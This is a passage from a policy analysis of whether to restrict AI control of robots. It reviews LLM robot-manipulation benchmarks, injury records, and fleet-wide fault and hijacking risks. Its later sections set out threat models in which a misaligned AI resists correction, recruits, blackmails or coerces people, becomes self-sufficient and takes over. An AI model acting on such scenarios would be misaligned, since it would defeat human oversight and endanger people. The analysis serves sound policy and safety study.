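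Measured success rates were more mixed than the videos. In a test by Robocurve, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), also from September, tested the coding agents Codex and Claude Code on real robots. They succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations.

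*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports an October test in which the data company Toloka had Astra control a two-armed robot. Astra picked out the right object in 90% of trials, at about $5 a trial, compared with 30% for conventional control software. On an easier test, where it could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded 25% of the time. Ready-made movements can make a strong model perform worse if they keep it from adjusting its own movements.

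The strongest evidence comes from an Apple paper, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a real robot arm. The model had three cameras and programming functions, but no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. It wrote and ran code to move the gripper, looked at the result and continued. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, nine on each of twelve tasks. Two leading specialised models, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, succeeded in 49 and 30.

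Some of its solutions were inventive. When a bottle was out of reach, the model used a wooden spoon to tip it closer. When an upturned bowl on the bin was too wide to grip, the model slid the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the specialised models, because their trials ended if the arm hit something and shut itself down, while Opus 5.5 could clear the fault and continue. Without this advantage, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 94 trials, still nearly twice as many as the better specialised model.

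The table sets this result beside the two earlier arm tests.

| | Tsui and colleagues | Berman and colleagues | Bagherieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview, the best of those tested | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Arm | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
| Information | Exact object positions | Camera images and gripper forces | Camera images, with software that models the scene in 3D |
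| Commands | Scripts of target positions | One small movement at a time | Code that sends whole paths |
| Attempts | Repeated until success or surrender | One, with corrections on the way | One, with corrections on the way |
| Success | 84.9% to 96% | 5.5% | 96.3% |

Better models explain much of the rise. With the same Apple software on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 35.2%, Opus 5.5 scored 82.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.6%. The best specialised model on the public leaderboard scored 51.0%.

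The surrounding software explains much of the rest. On 30 of these tasks, Opus 5.5 had scored only 25.3% with another team's software, but it scored 84.7% with Apple's. A regulator that tested Opus 5.5 in October with the wrong software would have concluded that it was bad at robotics. Cheap sensors are less of an obstacle than one might expect, since Opus 5.5 still scored 75.8% using ordinary camera images without depth readings or camera calibration.

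O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, warns that simulated scores often don't hold up in real deployments. That is fair in general, but Apple's real-arm trials produced higher scores than its simulated ones. NVIDIA, which runs the RoboLab leaderboard, also finds that models rank on RoboLab much as they do on a benchmark that uses real robots. The better reason for caution is that the real-arm trials took place on a tidy table where nothing moved unless the robot moved it.

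### Slow, expensive and bad at laundry

Opus 5.5 took an average of 280 seconds for each success in Apple's real trials, and the arm stood still for 211 of them while the model reasoned. FLUX 3 Action averaged 44 seconds and π0.5 averaged 62, though they succeeded fewer times and generally on easier tasks. If Opus 5.5's reasoning became ten times faster and nothing else changed, its average would drop to about 90 seconds. The model also can't change a movement once it has started, so it can't respond to a slipping cup or a child's hand until its next turn. Bagherieh and colleagues say that neither such systems nor the specialised ones are ready yet for critical uses.

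Humanoids remain much harder for AI models to control than robot arms. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test on a simulated Unitree G1, the same type of robot that no model could get to stand up in July. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, kept its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7.

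The average combines very different results on different tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The walking result doesn't overturn Anthropic's finding from July, because getting a robot to walk to a place is a different problem from getting it off the floor.

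General-purpose models are similarly limited when they control real robots. The best one completes one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks on RoboDojo-RC, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a November analysis by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Those figures seem to include the failures, so a single attempt takes roughly three minutes and costs roughly $11.50.

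Specialised models are still the better choice for repetitive jobs that must be done fast. Figure's humanoid, which runs on models trained for it, has filled a dishwasher in a company demonstration. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist reported that its model GEN-1 averaged 99% on simple tasks, compared with 64% for earlier models. It also reported that GEN-1 worked about three times faster than the previous best and needed only one hour of robot data for each result. Generalist chose the tasks itself, and its results don't contradict Apple's comparison, which used varied instructions and no training on the tasks. Collecting an hour of data is practical for a factory job that will be repeated a million times, but not for every household chore. Russ Tedrake of MIT, whom O'Shei cites, similarly says that companies on factory floors gather data from the site that general datasets can't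 reproduce.

At least one large developer is betting on general models anyway. On 13 November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers to other teams.

### How fast the gap is closing

Playground measures progress by the odds that the best available model outscores an older model, π0, on the same benchmark. For two years those odds doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks, and they are now about 100 to 1.

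If the faster pace holds for a year, the leading model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, at about $12 each. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter. The faster trend rests on less than three months of data, and two models released within eight days of each other, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, account for much of it. The slower figure is safer for planning, though a legislature that takes two years to pass a bill should not rely on it.

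Forecasts depend on what caused the recent jump. In June, Ilie and colleagues wrote that Claude's progress with robots had come from general improvement, without a concerted effort at robotics. Playground finds that the newest leading models do much better with robots than their coding ability or general intelligence predicts. It suggests that laboratories may have begun to train models specifically for robot use, though its public results can't confirm this. If they have, progress depends partly on what a few companies choose to train for, and it could speed up or stall more suddenly than a trend line suggests.

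Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said in October that robots might tidy a room on instruction by the end of 2026 or in 2027, according to the Chinese press report *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026). The laundry results make the earlier date look optimistic, and Wang has a commercial interest in high expectations because his company sells robots.

### Which restrictions would bind first

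A ban on all AI control of machinery would have an immediate effect, mostly on machines that run specialised software. Requirements such as testing and certification would also affect specialised systems first, because those are the ones companies can sell for work at normal speed.

A ban that covered only very capable general-purpose models would stop few commercial robots in December 2026, because hardly anyone will pay several dollars and wait five minutes for a robot to move a bowl. It would immediately affect research groups, as well as laboratories, where robot arms can work slowly and good decisions matter more than quick ones. Depending on its wording, it would also cover products in which a general-purpose model plans and a specialised model moves the joints. This arrangement already works and avoids most of the delay, so a ban that covered planning would have practical effects years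 before one that covered only direct control of movement.

A ban on using the most capable models in humanoid robots would forbid almost nothing that works today. It would start to matter once general models can do ordinary chores with two hands. According to Playground's two projections, that could be one year away or several. Passing the ban early would disrupt little, but its drafters would have to guess what the systems will look like.

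Thresholds based on performance would quickly become outdated. Opus 4.5 scored 35.2% on RoboLab-120, which would have passed as harmless, but a successor more than doubled that score within about a year. A threshold based on speed would also fail, because an agent can write down what it has learned and work faster next time.

Bagherieh and colleagues tested whether practice helps an AI agent control robots, using the 42 simulated two-armed tasks in a benchmark that *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced in July. Practice raised Opus 5.5's success rate from 26.4% to 84.1%, although it changed only a folder of notes and code, not the model itself. Reusing that code also halved the number of times the agent had to call the model.

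The notes also worked for other models. The smaller Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% with memory from its own practice and 42.7% with the notes that Opus 5.5 had written. The same change took Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which anyone can download, from 19.3% to 45.4%. A rule that kept the strongest models out of robots would therefore leave a loophole unless it also covered what those models write for weaker ones.

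Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 64.9% on RoboLab-120 with Apple's software, even without notes from another model, well above the best specialised model on the leaderboard. So if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused to let their models control robots, they would keep the most reliable agents off robots for now, but other general-purpose models could still control them.

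## The case for restriction from accidents and hijacked robots

Two of the dangers from robots don't depend on an AI having aims of its own. A controller can make a mistake, and an attacker can take a robot over. Perlo and colleagues divide physical risks into accidental and purposeful harm, while Vermeer and colleagues concentrate on hijacked robots. Neither paper sets out a formal argument, but together they support one with four premises and a conclusion:

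1. Robots can cause physical harm quickly, and often nobody can undo it.
2. Learned controllers make mistakes that collision limits don't catch.
3. Robots that share software can fail together, and an attacker can take them over together.
4. A robot could do more harm the more mobile and dexterous it is, and the more computing power it carries.
5. Lawmakers should therefore limit some combinations of these capabilities.

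### Fast harm, sometimes permanent

In 2021 an engineer at Tesla's factory in Texas started work on three robots without realising that one was still on. According to Fortune (2023), the robot pinned the engineer against a surface and dug its claws into their back and arm until a colleague hit the emergency stop.

A stop button helps only if somebody is there to press it. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes the first robot-related death in the US, at a car plant in 1979. A robot arm hit a worker and kept running, and nobody found the body for half an hour.

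The claim that the harm is often irreversible has weaker support, and for factory robots "sometimes" would be more accurate. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 insurance claims for injuries at work. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or at most a week off. About 7% ended in permanent disability or death, including six workers who could never work again and one who died. Many of the claims had little to do with a robot's movements. A fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts, and in at least 19% the robot had no power.

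### The injury record

Researchers have much better figures for industrial robots than for newer kinds, and almost none of the figures are rates per robot. The table lists the main counts and what each can be compared with.

| Robots | Place and period | Recorded harm | Denominator or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fixed industrial robots | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | Worldwide installations rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 a year |
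| Mostly fixed industrial robots | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 insurance claims | The insurer covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers |
| Industrial robots | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents that injured operators | Manufacturing had 89% of the robots and over 95% of the accidents |
| Mobile robots at work | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 64 of the 1,076 claims | Same insured workers, with no count of mobile robots |
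| Humanoids | Press reports, December 2025 to August 2026 | 4 injuries | Makers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, plus smaller ones |

Layne found the 41 US deaths through a keyword search of official records. In 32 of them, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, and 24 happened during maintenance. The number of deaths barely changed over the period even as robots became much more common, which suggests that each robot became less dangerous. But the total depends heavily on the method. NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 deaths in a slightly shorter period. Layne thinks the keyword search missed some deaths, partly because nobody has a clear definition of a robot.

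In Ohio, annual claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards and better technology may have helped. The Korean figures in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* show no comparable fall, ranging from 27 to 49 accidents a year.

There is little injury data on service robots, such as delivery carts and cleaning machines. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from the US public health agency CDC, explains that injuries from newer robots are poorly documented and have no standard classification codes. A low count could therefore mean either that the robots are safe or that many injuries go unrecorded.

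The humanoid injuries come from news reports, most of them collected by an OECD monitor whose summaries are AI-generated:

- A Unitree G1 that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer (OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025)).
- A humanoid at a demonstration in Chengdu collided with an elderly spectator (OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026)).
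- A humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public show, as reported by Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*.
- A Unitree robot doing martial arts at a museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth (OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026)).

Four injuries among several thousand machines might be a high or low rate, depending on how many hours the robots spent near people and how many accidents never reached the news. The robots' strength is a separate worry. A former Figure engineer alleges in a lawsuit that the company's humanoids could fracture a human skull, according to OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025).

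An obvious reply is that ordinary machines also kill people. LexisNexis (2015) reports that they kill about 770 US workers a year, accounting for 13% of all deaths at work, while robots kill about two. Its source, Marsh and Fosbroke's *Trends of Occupational Fatalities Involving Machines, United States, 1992–2010*, found that the rate of machine-related deaths fell by an average of 2.8% a year. Societies have mostly managed this danger with guards, training and shutdown procedures rather than bans.

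The low death toll is a good reply to anyone who thinks that robots are uniquely deadly, but it is a weaker argument against restricting new kinds of robot. The record mostly covers fixed machines, many of them behind fences, and those physical restrictions may partly explain why the toll is low. We can infer little from it about the risk from a humanoid that walks among children in a museum.

### Harm without a collision

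A robot can stay within every force limit and still cause harm, as when it hands a knife to a toddler. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a robot that places a full glass of milk on a tilted table, which can leave broken glass on the floor. They say this robot lacks semantic understanding, meaning that it doesn't predict what the objects around it are likely to do. They also warn that a vision-language-action model may misidentify an object and then make a plausible but dangerous plan around it.

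Developers often train controllers in simulation, and a controller that works there may fail in a real room, a problem known as the reality gap. Perlo and colleagues also imagine a group of robots that get stuck in a jam and run people over while trying to free themselves, even though each robot's behavior might be sensible when considered alone.

These examples show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The humanoid accidents above are weak evidence of such failures, because a robot can perform a martial arts routine from a script, and a barrier would have protected the children without any improvement in the software. But in Prada's report, engineers said the robot that kicked the child was working "as intended", which illustrates that a robot can hurt someone without malfunctioning.

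Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. That is more worrying, but it doesn't show that the AI misunderstood anything, since injuries might also rise because the robots made everyone work faster.

Ordinary collision protection also has gaps. For example, a system that recognises a whole person may miss a hand. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US safety regulator OSHA, recommends guards and sensors that can detect individual limbs, as well as measures to reduce finger amputations.

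More capable AI might prevent many of these accidents, which is a problem for advocates of restriction. A model that can account for a sloping table is less likely to spill the milk. If lawmakers banned only the most capable models from robots, owners would use less capable ones, and accidents of this kind could increase. Mistakes by learned controllers are a good reason to test how well any controller handles its job and to keep physical limits as a backup, but not to single out the best models.

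### One fault in 100,000 robots

A software fault differs from a worn gear in that many robots can have it at the same time. Suppose 100,000 robots are in use, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a dangerous fault. The expected number of faults is

100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 a day,

or about 37 a year. This average is the same whether each robot fails independently or a single shared fault hits all of them. The pattern of failures, though, is completely different.

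| | Independent faults | One fault shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected faults per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that any robot fails on a given day | About 9.5% | 0.0001% |
| Robots that fail on such a day | Usually 1 | 100,000 |
| Average time between such days | About 10 days | About 2,700 years |

A day with 100,000 accidents is probably more than 100,000 times as bad as a day with one, so a regulator has reason to consider whether accidents would happen together. Hospitals can treat one injured person every ten days, but not tens of thousands at once. Vermeer and colleagues add that if robots have taken over much of the repair work, a society that has to do without them may be short of trained people. A fault that hits every robot at once also gives the maker no chance to learn from the first accident before many others happen, as it could if the faults were independent.

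Shared faults are also much harder to rule out by experience. If all 100,000 robots run for 30 days without a dangerous fault, they accumulate 3 million robot-days. If faults are independent, this shows with 95% confidence that each robot's daily risk is at most about one in a million. But if the only possible fault is a shared one, all the robots would fail together, so the same month counts as only 30 trials and rules out only a daily risk above about 10%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 8,200 years without a failure.

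A company could therefore have an excellent safety record and still know very little about its risk of a fleet-wide failure. The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and real fleets fall between the two extremes. A bad update might affect only the robots that have installed it, and a fault might appear only in certain rooms. Shared software also has an advantage, because the maker can fix a problem in every robot as soon as it is found in one.

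### Taking over many robots at once

Chance faults might be rare, but an attacker can search for a shared weakness and choose when to use it. Early in 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, tried to steer a new DJI robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller, using an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then gave Azdoufal an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including their live cameras (Lichtenberg, 2026). DJI said it had already found the problem itself, but its first patch hadn't reached every server, according to DroneXL (2026).

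Other robots have similar weaknesses. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a flaw through which one Shark vacuum could send commands to others, and another that let a nearby researcher take full control of a Unitree G1. The researcher thinks a hijacked G1 could pass the attack to another, though the test involved only two robots in a room. Perlo and colleagues also cite work in which researchers made robot controllers violate their safety rules.

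A hijacked vacuum can spy on a household but can't do much to hurt anyone. Vermeer and colleagues worry about more capable robots, and warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Someone has to direct a hijacked robot, and a person with a game controller can steer only one at a time. An AI might direct thousands at once and let each adapt to its surroundings, so the attacker would no longer need thousands of helpers.

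Vermeer and colleagues' threat table sorts threats by actor and level of harm. The levels are intimidation, violence, considerable damage and catastrophic damage. Individuals could reach the first three, and organised groups and hostile states could reach all four. Vermeer and colleagues also consider an AI acting on its own aims as a possible attacker. They see a further risk in relying on robots from China, since its government might gain access to them through the manufacturers.

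This analysis presents scenarios without estimating how likely they are. The scenarios are set in a future with artificial general intelligence and many more capable robots. The "millions" include cars, drones and household machines. Today, many industrial robots are still hard for outside software to control, most household robots can't handle objects, and capable humanoids are rare. So the warning is about a fleet that companies might build over the next several years. Vermeer and colleagues see this as a reason to act early, because designs and standards are easier to change before the robots are everywhere.

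A stronger objection is that companies already know how to prevent much of this. Vermeer and colleagues accept that existing security practice could reduce the risks, "if properly applied". The recent cases partly support them, because two companies issued fixes that didn't require a ban on any kind of robot. SharkNinja, which makes the Shark vacuums, fixed its flaw on its servers, so owners had nothing to install. Unitree added a missing check to its cloud service and then released new software that reportedly blocks the attack on the G1.

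But companies often don't apply good practice properly. On 2 December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference published a database of known flaws in robots and related software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only about half of the flaws specific to robots (127 of 255) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the others may have unconfirmed fixes. The group judged that 81 of the 255 could have serious physical effects, but stressed that this was its own analysis, not a count of real attacks.

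Research has a similar imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and standards. Better security can also keep a stranger from hijacking a robot, but it can't stop an owner from using the robot to frighten a neighbour.

### Mobility, dexterity and on-board computing

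Vermeer and colleagues point out that these three features make a robot more useful as well as more dangerous, so a law can't simply remove the harmful part.

Mobility matters because people can step out of a fixed arm's reach, but a walking robot can follow them. Dexterity allows a robot to use tools and open doors made for human hands, so its designers can't list everything it might do. A hijacked robot with a powerful on-board computer can keep acting after someone cuts its internet connection.

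The injury data aren't enough to test these claims. Stationary robots account for 34 of the 41 deaths that Layne found, but most industrial robots are stationary, so the count doesn't show that they are more dangerous than mobile ones. Comparing the two would require deaths per robot or, better, deaths per hour that robots spend near people.

The list also leaves out weight and speed, which are important in accidents. A heavy arm can crush someone even if it isn't dexterous, and a light robot may be fairly harmless if it falls over, however dexterous it is. Mobility and dexterity matter more for deliberate misuse, because an attacker benefits from a robot that can do many things.

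On-board computing is the least convincing item. A model in a data centre can already plan a robot's actions, so a robot with a weak computer may still be capable. If a law limited only the chips inside robots, developers would have more reason to move the planning to the cloud. The provider could then cut off a hijacked robot, but a fault or a break-in at the provider might affect every robot that relies on it, which is the kind of shared failure that the restriction should prevent.

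### Which combinations to limit

Vermeer and colleagues support some bans, although they think the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most contexts. They want most limits to depend on where a robot works, because a robot worth having in a warehouse can be a bad idea in a military command centre. They would reserve bans in every civilian setting for the most dangerous combinations, such as robots with both weapons and artificial general intelligence.

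The accidents support keeping people away from strong, fast robots and testing controllers before the robots work near the public. Both measures make sense whether a robot runs a simple script or a leading AI model. For example, the girl in Hubei needed more distance from the robot regardless of its software.

The argument from hijacking supports a narrower limit on large fleets of mobile, dexterous robots that share software and accept remote commands. The limit should depend on the size of the fleet as well as the features of each robot. A university's only humanoid may be identical to one in a fleet of 100,000, but a weakness in their shared software is a much bigger problem in the fleet. A law could therefore leave small research projects mostly alone and become stricter as a company connects more robots to the same system.

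Lawmakers could also encourage robot makers to use different software, so that one flaw affects fewer robots. This would make the worst case less severe, but it could increase the number of smaller incidents if small companies are worse at security than large ones.

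## Whether withholding robots would keep a very capable AI under human control

Beyond accidents and hijackings, another argument for restriction supposes a very capable AI that pursues aims its makers never intended and resists correction. Such an AI would still be software, so perhaps people could keep it harmless by never letting it control robots. A reader of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, suggested banning dexterous robots so that computers would still need people. This containment argument has three premises and a conclusion:

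1. An AI that displaced human control would have to act physically.
2. It could not do enough physically without robots.
3. People can withhold robots from it.
4. Withholding robots therefore limits the harm it could do.

The argument is appealing because knowing how to make something is different from being able to make it. A historical example from the same discussion is that Europeans who landed in the Americas without modern tools or weapons would have needed decades to build guns from scratch.

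### Getting people to do the physical work

Running a country takes physical work, such as guarding prisons and fuelling power stations, but rulers leave almost all of it to other people. An AI without robots could do the same, and take control away from governments if enough people followed its instructions.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that premise in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do, and that it could get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. They point out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They add that when OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back,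 although the model had not been trying to recruit supporters.

The prison comparison is imperfect because a crime boss usually builds a loyal and frightened network before going to prison. An AI would have to start from nothing, though it could approach far more people at once. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could have the advantage if they outnumbered people, commanded more resources and coordinated with each other.

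AI agents began hiring people for physical tasks in 2026. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February, lets agents search for, contact and pay workers. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). The paper compares the site to services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, except that RentAHuman's workers can act in the physical world. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver more beer when the supply was low.

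These figures probably exaggerate how much real hiring happens. heise online's *Rent a human* found nonsense tasks that were probably meant to feed the hype, and some of the requests are written by people rather than AI. Zhu and Cai want researchers to repeat the early measurements on other platforms before anyone generalises from them.

Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses, provides a more convincing example. When its café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). At its San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural. When it later recommended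 dismissing an employee, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

This shows that an AI can recruit and supervise people for ordinary wages, but not that people would help an AI against other people. Andon Labs legally employed Luna's staff and guaranteed their pay, and the work was harmless. But workers can refuse to take part in a harmful plan only if they recognise it. Zhu and Cai warn that a dangerous project can consist of steps that each look innocent, so a worker who sees only one may have no reason to object.

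An AI might also cause physical effects without robots or recruits. AI agents already control part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and anyone who gained access to a plant's controls could change how the plant runs. A law that covered only robots would not restrict this kind of access.

The second premise is therefore false if "enough" means enough to gain a great deal of power, but it is much more plausible if the word means enough to get by without people altogether.

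### Keeping power without people

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI first takes power in one country by manipulating people and working with them, and only then builds the robots that would let it manage without human help.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls the final stage self-sufficient AI. She defines it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair the power supply and replace worn-out buildings and chips. To keep growing, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres.

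An AI that killed everyone before this point would also destroy itself. If it understands this and wants to survive, it has a strong reason to keep people alive for as long as it needs them. That limits the risk of the worst outcome, but it wouldn't restrain an AI that miscalculates or doesn't care about its own survival.

Withholding robots would not guarantee that humans stay in control. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

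Self-sufficiency depends on what people allow AI to do as well as on what it can do. Cotra gives the example of a society where people still build and maintain the power plants. If everyone died, even a very capable AI might struggle to build robots quickly enough to keep the electricity on. This is the strongest case for withholding robots, because here the restriction could make a difference. But Cotra doesn't expect such restraint by default. Once AI can do all the work of producing AI, she expects the companies involved to automate as fast as they can, and she doubts that regulation would delay them by more than a couple of years.

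### When AI could do without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when self-sufficient AI will arrive.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years |
| Main obstacle | The AI that controls the robots | Robots' hands, energy use, reliability and repair costs |
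| Unwritten know-how in chip factories | AI could learn it in training or by trial and error | Rebuilding it could take decades |
| People still needed near the end | Perhaps only thousands | Many more, possibly tens of millions |
| What to watch | Automation of any kind in the AI supply chain | Large numbers of cheap, durable humanoids |

Lee also sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Much of his doubt comes from watching simple robots spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

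Recent tests of robot arms support Cotra's view that software is the main obstacle. In Apple's trials, Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than specialised models on the same arm, so the improvement came from the software. But those trials lasted minutes at a tidy table, so they don't address Lee's concern about whether a robot still works after months in a mine.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of online essays about automated economies, estimates that only 33% of the tasks needed to run an economy that makes its own robots require movement and manual dexterity. Half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors and 18% is maintenance and repair.

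The series also considers an objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Human dexterity relies on about 17,000 touch receptors in the hand, and Brooks argues that today's humanoids won't learn to match it because their developers don't try to reproduce this sense. The series replies that people who use split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, can still farm and weld. That is a good answer for many jobs, but it is less convincing for repairs, which the series itself considers particularly hard to automate because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places.

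The number of robots matters as well as their quality. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. If sales of full-size humanoids doubled every year from the 7,000 sold in 2025, they would pass 10 million a year in 2036. That fits Cotra's forecast reasonably well, but only if the doubling has already begun and the robots can do the work. Lee doubts both, and thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

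Cotra also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots by inventing a small, partly biological technology that reproduces itself. Lee thinks this could take decades. A ban on robots would not prevent such an invention.

### What people could do with the leverage

Even if withholding robots wouldn't contain an AI, it would leave people with some leverage. The workers who run power stations could stop work, so an AI that needed their help would have to persuade, pay or frighten them.

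This leverage weakens as the AI needs fewer people. Suppose 100 million people could do the necessary jobs. If the AI needs 10 million workers, it must win over or coerce one person in ten. If better machines reduce the number to 1,000, one person in 100,000 is enough. Cotra also argues that a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough, and would like researchers to track how many people the AI supply chain needs each year.

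Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. Yet many dictators stay in power for decades, because each person who refuses to cooperate takes a risk and can't be sure that others will join in. An AI that monitored most communication could make a strike even harder to organise, and strikers who cut the power to a data centre might also cut it to their own homes.

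People can also lose this leverage long before the last worker leaves. Alt and colleagues warn that when machines take over a process, people gradually lose the practical knowledge they need to perform, maintain or even control it. Companies then redesign the workplace around the machines, which makes the change hard to reverse.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones for automating any industry. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can just about keep production going without people. At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output, so people would have no leverage left.

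Cotra expects AI research to pass all three milestones first, perhaps within about five years, and the physical production of chips and power to pass them later. A restriction on robots could lengthen the time in between, when AI designs its own successors but still needs people to build the hardware. People could use that time to test the systems or agree on what to do about them.

How much time a restriction would gain depends on how quickly capable robots spread. If Lee is right, that will take decades anyway, so an early ban would gain little. If Cotra is right, a restriction could matter a great deal within ten years, but it would also face the strongest commercial pressure. Either way, it would do the most good in power stations, chip factories and robot factories, while keeping AI out of household appliances such as dishwashers would add almost no leverage.

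### Whether anyone can withhold robots

The third premise is partly true today because there aren't enough robots. Factories have about 5 million industrial robots, most of them built into a particular production line. An AI that took over all of them would still depend on a huge human workforce.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect more robots to become available to AI without any effort by the AI. The longer it takes for AI to become very capable, the more robots there will be for it to use. Companies may also put their AI in charge of whole fleets because it is convenient. If they don't, an AI might take robots by hacking them, as people already have, or by tricking their owners.

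Withholding only humanoid robots wouldn't be enough. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI with human-level abilities could run routine factory work with existing kinds of arms, simple grippers and wheeled robots. Another 6% of the necessary tasks consist of operating machines such as cars and cranes, which an AI could do with some added sensors.

The potential profit from using robots makes any restriction harder to keep. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces one worker who costs $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This estimate leaves out electricity, computing and repairs, and Lee would call repairs the main problem. But even a robot that took two years to pay for itself would attract plenty of buyers.

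Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, concludes that a ban on robots would be very hard to maintain. If one US state banned them, the factories would move to another. Even an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough, because the two would also have to keep all other countries from buying or building the robots and the AI. Binder expects that some country would allow the robots, because any country that did would soon be much richer.

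That is a strong objection to relying on a permanent ban. A delay could still be useful, especially if it covers the countries that make most of the chips and robots. But each year of delay may be harder to secure than the last, as more people notice what they could earn by ignoring the restrictions.

### Coups without soldiers

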